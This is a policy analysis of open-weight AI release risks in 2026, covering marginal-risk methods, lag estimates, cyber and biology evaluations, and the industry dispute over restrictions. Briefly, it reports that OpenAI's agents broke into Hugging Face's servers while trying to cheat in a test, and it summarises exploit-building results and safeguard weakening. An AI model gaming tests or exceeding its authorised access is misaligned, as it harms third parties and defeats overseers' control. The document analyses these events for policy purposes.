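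OpenAI's results with gpt-oss seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI cut several sets of biological training data by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The results probably differ because half the data was still plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant text. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" the data unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what the model still knows.

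The results for gpt-oss also don't transfer to newer models. OpenAI has acknowledged that eleven months after gpt-oss was released, its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers while trying to cheat in a test. CBS News reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, claims its open-weight model Kimi K3 outperforms some leading closed models in certain kinds of work. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned against comparing each release only with earlier ones, because a series of small steps could still lead to a dangerous model.

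### How Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 breach

The break-in also provided the best-known example of an open-weight model helping defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. They first tried closed models (Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune, 2026) through commercial services. The services blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

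Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

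In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, blames the refusals on the lack of a procedure for verifying legitimate investigators. Such a procedure would have removed one of Hugging Face's reasons for using GLM-5.2, but not the other, which was to avoid sending stolen credentials to an outside company during a breach.

The case is strong evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable model under their own control, but weaker evidence that they need one as powerful as the attacker's. The attacking agents ran on models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, while GLM-5.2 was enough for Hugging Face because reading a log is a different task from breaking into a network. The case also doesn't show how much attackers would gain from open weights, since these agents ran on closed models. OpenAI could trace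 the attack to its own agents, but no developer could have done that if criminals had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Does access favour attackers or defenders?

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter, which Microsoft published, argue that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attackers who use AI. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that nobody can control the weights after release.

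Amodei replied for Anthropic within days. He opposes a ban on open-weight models, but thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid vaccines.

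The letter focuses on cybersecurity and Amodei on biology. Each field suits the side that chose it, because defenders can usually patch software much faster than they can produce a vaccine, so both sides could be right about their own example. The letter is also too quick to treat a need for access as a need for open weights, since a verified defender could get help from a closed model without its weights being released to everyone. Its signatories need to show that closed services aren't enough, and the Hugging Face case supports them on that. Amodei describes what a future model may do but cites no test in which a model has done it.

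Amodei wants to settle the matter with rigorous testing before release. Tests like OpenAI's would help, but they mainly measure what an attacker could do and don't show how much defenders would gain or how soon.

In cybersecurity, developers could measure how much a model helps defenders and attackers while software maintainers have early access to it, as in the staged releases that Casper and colleagues recommend. They could count the serious flaws that the maintainers fix and the users who install the patches. A separate team with the same model and computing budget could look for flaws that still worked against those users. Release would favour defenders if that team found fewer such flaws each week, and attackers if it kept finding them faster than patches reached users.

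The equivalent evidence in biology would come from supervised laboratory trials in which novices attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills, with and without a model. Researchers would also have to estimate how much time the same model saves in detecting an outbreak and in developing, making and distributing a vaccine. Amodei's case would be much weaker if novices with a model still failed at the tasks, and much stronger if they succeeded and the model sped up only the design of the vaccine, because trials and manufacturing would still take months.

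## How much risk does open release add?

People who download an AI model to do harm can usually also use search engines, some closed models and earlier open-weight models. Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with these tools. How much a test result matters, whether alarming or modest, therefore depends partly on whether older tools would have given the same help.

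### Six steps for assessing a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security for estimating marginal risk. They apply it to one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
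3. Establish which defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step depends on what the open model is compared with. A model that only repeats information from Wikipedia about a pathogen adds no risk. Compared with a closed model, an open one may add less risk than it seems to, because users can sometimes get around the closed model's safeguards.

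Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left out part of this analysis. Those six hadn't shown on their own that open models made the problem worse, though they weren't necessarily wrong. The researchers then worked through two cases themselves.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
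|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individual hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one chat bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| Added by open models | No known case of successful misuse | Vast numbers of images, made by people without special skills |
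| New defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because many models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released will go on being misused |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The conclusion about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024 and depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Tests in 2026 have cast doubt on that assumption. The conclusion about images has held up better, because nobody can withdraw the models that people were already misusing.

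Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the risk with the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### The problem of small steps

If developers compare each new open-weight model only with the last, every release can look acceptable while the expected harm compounds. OpenAI's researchers warned of this problem when they tested gpt-oss. If each model raised the expected harm by a hypothetical 10% over the one before, the harm would reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases.

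A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical when those safeguards fail. It recommends agreeing in advance on which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

Supporters of the marginal approach can answer that it gives the right advice to a single developer, because withholding a model protects hardly anyone when an available open-weight model already matches it. They can also change the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations, such as one in which the developer had offered the model only as a service. A government could compare every release with the models available on a fixed date and limit the total increase in risk.

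A fixed baseline would stop total risk from rising unnoticed, but it would be unfair to later developers. Once early releases had used up the permitted increase, the government would have to refuse even a model that added almost no risk. It could avoid this only by acting before the first model with a new dangerous ability was released. The small-steps objection is therefore a good reason to track total risk, but not to withhold a model that merely matches existing ones.

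### How far open-weight models are behind

The open-weight lag is how long the best open-weight model takes to gain a capability after the best closed model has it. Defenders with access to the closed model can use that time to prepare for everyone else getting the capability.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the general lag of the best open-weight models had averaged four months since January. That was a gap of 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months.

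The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only the ability to attack computers. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking codes. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

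The other kind of test requires a long attack on a simulated network. In one called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and they contain no defenders who might notice the attack.

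The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 it found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, security and cost, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model's general ability with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

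In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a new cyber estimate based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The estimate used an index of about fifteen benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, most of them test whether a model can build an exploit, which is a working attack on a known flaw.

| Source | Date (2026) | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
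|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best models since January | General | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

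The differences come partly from the tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, which would make the measured lag too short. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though some of that difference may come from outside hosts running the open models badly. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, adds that CAISI and Epoch AI test coding with very simple tools instead of the software that models learn to use in training.

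Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. There is no clear trend, because the general lag grew slightly on Epoch AI's index while the cyber lag shrank in AISI's tests.

### Kimi K3 and the limits of the lag

The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models had to exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The other was The Last Ones.

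| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to take full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the American models' average score and GLM-5.2's failure to take full control. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if given initial access.

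Kimi K3 is weaker at attacks than at general tasks, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced attack requests, so text gathered that way would contain few examples of such attacks. If this explanation is right, filters on closed models may slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight ones, but the explanation rests on an allegation.

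The lag can also make an open-weight model look less important than it is. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the models' full ability. The public uses those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A model several months behind may therefore be the strongest a criminal can use freely. It may also be cheaper. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

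### Abusive imagery

The evidence of actual harm is strongest for nonconsensual sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which such images, made with open models, caused clear harm. Users can fine-tune an image model on photographs of a particular person and share the tuned model, which others can then use without any skill. The researchers also feared that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police.

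The image models available in early 2024 were enough to cause this harm, so restricting a leading language model would do little to prevent it. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more practical to stop people from distributing the images and the models made specially to produce them.

### Cyber attacks

Open-weight models have become much better at attacking computers since Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk low. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

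The developers of the Firefox browser publish corrections to its source code before the corrected version reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had worked backwards from these corrections to the flaws and built exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

These were researchers' experiments, not crimes, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on closed models. A lack of recorded attacks with open-weight models is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because victims can report a break-in without knowing which model the attacker used.

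### Biology

Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. Information may not be the main obstacle anyway, since an attacker also needs practical skill.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical skill directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic material. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

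The participants with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the trial could not rule out either a small disadvantage or a large benefit.

The trial is good evidence that the mid-2025 models it tested did not turn many novices into competent virologists. Models have improved greatly since, so it cannot show what a late-2026 model would do. It also compared models with the internet, not open models with closed ones.

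CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 address that last comparison only indirectly. The model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the results show only that GLM-5.2's refusals were weaker than the American models', and users could have removed those refusals from the weights anyway.

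### A worked calculation

A rough estimate of marginal risk needs three numbers:

Added harm = people who gain access only through open release × rise in their chance of success × harm per success

This example uses a hypothetical model that can help people break into company networks and make a pathogen. All the numbers are invented. The table gives chances over one year, with two estimates for the pathogen.

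| | Network attacks | Pathogen, higher estimate | Pathogen, lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who gain access | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Rise in each person's chance of success | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Added harm per year | $20 million | $100 million | $10 million |

Suppose the release also brings benefits worth $50 million a year. The total added harm is $30 million on the lower estimate for the pathogen and $120 million on the higher one, so release is worthwhile only on the lower estimate. The decision therefore depends on the pathogen estimate, even though the pathogen would most likely never appear on either one. The network attacks, by contrast, would happen about a hundred times a year and leave plenty of evidence.

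No ordinary trial could show which estimate is right. If none of 100 novices succeeded at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is 3,000 times the higher estimate. Researchers would have to divide the work into stages, measure how much a model helps with each, and guess at the rest. People who fear a catastrophe can reasonably say that a lack of successes proves little. But they should also offer some evidence that the model helps with a stage at which attackers now fail. Without it, their argument has no limit, like Judge Warren's in the hydrogen-bomb case.

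The problem of small steps arises because the added harm depends on how many people gain access. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, a new release gives almost no one new access and so adds almost no harm, however dangerous both models are.

### What a few months are worth

A lag is only useful if defenders can finish their work in time. Suppose they start when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and an open-weight model matches it five months later. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how long people remain exposed after the open release, and how that changes if the developer waits three more months.

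| Time needed for defence | Exposure if released after 5 months | Exposure if released after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None |
| 8 months | 3 months | None |
| 36 months | 31 months | 28 months |

The extra delay achieves nothing where the defence is quick. It removes all of the exposure where the defence is almost ready, but only about a tenth where the defence takes three years, as it might for a vaccine or for old hospital equipment. A two-week delay like Z.ai's can help only defenders who are within two weeks of being ready. This assumes that nobody else releases an equally capable model during the delay, and that defenders can use the closed model, which Hugging Face could not do after its break-in.

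Defenders may also never finish their work, because every new fix gives attackers another opportunity. The Firefox exploits relied on flaws that the browser's developers had only just fixed. A head start of several months does not help with newly public flaws, so Firefox's developers would have to get fixes to users faster or publish the changed code later.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is optimistic about defence because he thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Delangue's point fits attacks that repeat a known method against organisations that update quickly, but hospitals are a fair example of organisations that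 don't.

### The argument for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander worries about the dangers of advanced AI, but in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) he argues against spending effort on an early ban. He thinks the public resists even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demands drastic action after the first sign of one. He concludes that people who fear a disaster should press for early action only if acting after that first sign would be too late.

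Alexander thinks a superintelligent AI's attempt to seize power meets this test, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He is less worried about open-weight models, because he estimates that they are about six months behind closed models and expects trustworthy closed systems to give warning.

Criminal hacking does not meet his test. Criminals might cause billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, but he expects the government would ban them long before the internet collapsed. Defenders might also cope better than he expects, and he thinks the benefits of open weights justify giving them the chance to try.

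Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological terrorism. Most people who attempt it are incompetent, and the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, which might mean two deaths from poisoned letters instead of one. He expects those two deaths to be enough for a ban.

He also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Biological terrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the time AI makes attacks twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. The public would then have no warning before a catastrophe. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should alarm the public in time.

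Some invented numbers show how much depends on that reply. Suppose people attempt such an attack once every two years on average, and the period between the two levels lasts one year. The chance that the period passes without an attempt is 61%, but it falls to 5% if AI makes attempts six times as frequent. The attempt must also fail or do limited damage, and investigators must discover that the attacker used AI, which may be difficult if the model ran on a private computer.

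Another weakness in Alexander's argument, which he does not address, is that a ban after the first deaths would stop new releases but leave every published model in circulation. Waiting is safe only if those models cannot be used for attacks much worse than the one that prompted the ban. That is plausible for hacking, where defenders can keep repairing systems after the ban. In biology, it depends on whether the first attacker made full use of the model. An incompetent terrorist might kill two people with a model that could have helped a competent one kill many more.

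## Who wants limits on open models, and who opposes them?

Few AI companies publicly oppose Scott Alexander's view that a ban on open-weight models can wait. When US officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed a letter against such limits. Anthropic refused to sign but also rejected a ban. The main disagreement is over whether the law should require developers to test very capable models before publishing the weights. Several of the companies have changed their practice over the years.

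### How developers' positions changed

After its delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI published no new open-weight language model for about five years. Meta, by contrast, began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023. Brooks (2025) reports in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that Meta once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny".

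American interest in open models revived after Chinese companies released strong ones, including DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August. It approved the release partly because gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, released two days later. Meta became more cautious that year. It delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama model, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable systems.

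Brooks, who used to run public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, thought the two companies were converging on an unspoken rule: "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge." Meta's October 2026 releases fit that rule. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) recounts that Meta released the closed Muse Wonder and published the weights of the weaker Muse Spark Open three days later. It is hard to infer a company's motives from such releases, because the model that is most dangerous to publish is usually also the one customers will pay most for, so a company could follow the rule out of either caution or greed.

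### The dispute of July 2026

By summer 2026, customers had a new reason to look for alternatives to closed American models. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its two most powerful models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone because it could not easily screen its users. OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Price probably explains much of the drop, since most of it must have come before the restrictions.

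On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models the company tested. Moonshot offered K3 as a service immediately and published the weights on 27 July. The announcement caused AI shares to fall, according to WAM's *China's Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said he wants to win users by being more open than his American competitors.

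Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the US government to keep companies from using Chinese models. Officials had considered several near-bans in 2025, including a trade blacklist, but colleagues who opposed regulation had blocked them. An unnamed source said leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition."

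The administration's public position was narrower. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable but defended open models and ordinary distillation.

Nvidia and Microsoft then led a public campaign against restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Microsoft and 24 other organisations, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, had signed the first version. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270.

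The signatories asked US policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. On distillation, they wanted targeted legal action against unlawful copying rather than sweeping limits on a common training technique. The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot, but Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, links it to Washington's reaction to K3.

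Amodei wrote on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Such a government could train a model in secret, so restricting open weights would not stop it. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with "serious alignment problems", meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, but that a ban would bind American businesses, which are unlikely to be the criminals.

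Anthropic asks for three other measures:

- The United States should sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling. China makes few advanced chips of its own.
- It should stop industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

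Amodei adds that the tests would need to apply worldwide, including in China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too.

According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI privately pressed for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic declined to comment. The report is hard to reconcile with Amodei's post unless Anthropic was lobbying only for the chip and distillation measures he openly supports. The newspaper relied largely on unnamed officials, and it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

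The administration backed away from broad restrictions, and the voluntary testing framework it agreed in August did not cover published open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, who concluded that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

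### Liberty

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees government restrictions as the greater danger at present because they would harm innovation and liberty. It argues that open models can keep a government from interfering with people's access to information and services. The events of June support this argument. By giving an order to one company, officials made a closed model unavailable, first to foreigners and in practice to everyone. They could not have done that to a model already running on thousands of private machines.

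*Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, from the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, makes a weaker version of the argument, that "there is nothing dangerous about transparency." Critics are concerned about misuse, though, and few object to people inspecting weights.

### Competition and control for customers

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, signed the letter despite having little in common with many of the other signatories. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, its chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), cites Mozilla's own estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money. Customers who can switch to an open model can bargain with companies that sell closed ones. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which sells programming tools built on other companies'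 models, said Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". Patience argues that open models limit what others can charge across the whole market, even if few customers choose them.

Brooks fears that without open models as good as the closed ones, workers and small businesses will "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". He also stresses that customers can adapt open models to their own needs. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen.

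Open weights alone may not keep customers free to switch companies. Krikorian expects companies to gain more of their power from the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. A business that stores years of records in one company's harness may find it hard to leave, even if it could replace the model in a day. He advises developers to use open harnesses and keep their data in portable formats.

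Krikorian is less convincing about misuse. He argues that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. But Anthropic has found and banned Claude users whose work might have supported biological weapons, so some dangerous people evidently do use closed services. Krikorian is right that banning them doesn't stop them from using open models instead.

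### National advantage

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China disagree about how to do it. The letter's signatories think that America will lead if its AI spreads into every industry, and that open models are the cheapest way to spread it. Amodei thinks the country needs to stay ahead in capability, so he puts chip controls first.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, makes a security case against Chinese models in particular. Running a Chinese model on an American computer sends no data to China, but its answers may still deny that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened. The essay also cites research in which the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 became up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when prompts touched on subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike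 was one of the first signatories of the July letter, so it evidently saw no contradiction between criticising a Chinese model and defending open weights.

The former official opposes an immediate ban because it could not recall weights that have already been downloaded and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The essay proposes testing Chinese models, publishing the results, and then restricting particular developers or uses where the results justify it. The concerns about Chinese models are about who trained them and how, so they would not justify restricting an open-weight model from Meta or Mistral.

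### Misuse and loss of control

Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". In his 2026 post, he instead says testing should determine whether open models are riskier than closed ones and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he mentions the research on GRAM as one promising approach.

Some researchers want stricter limits than he does. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Brooks, who argues against both ideas, reports that others have called for "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear policy, or for rules that keep open releases a certain distance behind closed ones.

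Hinton's comparison of open models to nuclear weapons exaggerates what a model supplies, because its user would still need a laboratory to make a weapon. But the case for an enforced gap between closed and open models doesn't depend on the comparison. The gap would probably let developers of closed models discover a dangerous ability while they could still monitor its use. The main practical objection is that American developers might hold back for a year while Moonshot or DeepSeek ignored the rule and published an equally capable model.

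Brooks also objects that restrictions need better evidence than their supporters have offered. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. Banks can help reduce the risk by blocking suspicious payments, and laboratories can help by checking orders for dangerous materials. His principle is reasonable, but he wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. This claim is hard to defend for hacking after GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits in 2026.

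Other AI researchers are more worried about losing control of AI than about criminals. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a separate letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories fear that competition will push companies to let AI systems do more and more AI research, faster than anyone can safely manage.

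That request does not single out open weights, but they could make pacing harder, because a government could not slow people who already had a model good enough to do research unless it also controlled their computing power. But closed weights do not prevent a loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's own closed models.

### What the companies stand to gain

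Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power (The Decoder, *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*). *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) and *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* (Hindustan Times) identify many of the interests involved.

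| Company | Main business in this dispute | What it gains or loses from open weights | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More models and more buyers, so less dependence on a few large labs | Led the letter |
| Microsoft and Google | Cloud services | Can charge customers to run open models | Signed |
| Replit | Products built on others' models | Cheaper models and more bargaining power | Signed |
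| Meta | Advertising | Can undercut closed competitors without harming its main business | Signed |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Faces cheaper competitors, but also fears government control of releases | Signed |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Faces cheaper competitors | Refused to sign, but opposed a ban |
| Moonshot | Its own service, and agreements with large hosts | Gains users abroad | Published Kimi K3 |

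Moonshot's interest comes partly from K3's licence. Companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can offer K3 commercially.

A company's financial interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Nvidia sells more chips when organisations run their own models, but Hugging Face did need such a model to investigate its break-in. Although Anthropic would profit if its competitors faced more rules, the letter's signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights. Outsiders can check both facts without trusting either company. A company's interests matter more when outsiders can't check what it says, as with an unpublished test or an account of its own motives.

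Krikorian notes that the loudest safety arguments came when open models had become cheap enough to threaten the companies selling closed ones. This timing is weak evidence of bad faith, because he also dates Amodei's warning to 2023, long before Kimi K3, and OpenAI was already worried about GPT-2 in 2019.

A position that would cost a company money deserves somewhat more trust. Anthropic opposes a ban on Chinese models, though it acknowledges that a ban would shield it from competition. Its other proposals would cost it less. Hindustan Times points out that chip controls, mandatory tests and action against distillation all favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that critics also call Anthropic an awkward opponent of copying, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. OpenAI has a similar problem, because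 it signed a letter defending distillation after accusing DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in breach of its terms. Both companies may be hypocrites, but that doesn't settle whether covert distillation should be legal.

### Where the two sides part

Despite their public quarrel, the letter's signatories and Anthropic both oppose a ban on open-weight models as a category, value the competition these models bring, and want legal action against unlawful distillation. Both also favour testing, but they differ on whether the law should require it and on what evidence would justify stopping a release.

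| | Letter's signatories | Brooks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all open-weight models | Oppose | Opposes | Opposes |
| Tests before release | Favour testing, but request no legal duty | Would accept a duty to get outside evaluations, if necessary | Wants a duty for all sufficiently capable models |
| Grounds for a restriction | "Real and demonstrated harms" | An unacceptable risk, supported by confident evidence | Test results, with no stated threshold |

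The hard case is a model that shows a dangerous ability in tests but has not yet hurt anyone. The signatories' standard suggests that the government should let the developer publish it. Amodei wants models tested before publication, but he doesn't specify in his post what should happen if a model fails. If the developer could publish anyway, Amodei's proposal would be close to what Brooks accepts, an outside evaluation followed by a documented decision. If failing blocked publication, the test would amount to a ban on that model.

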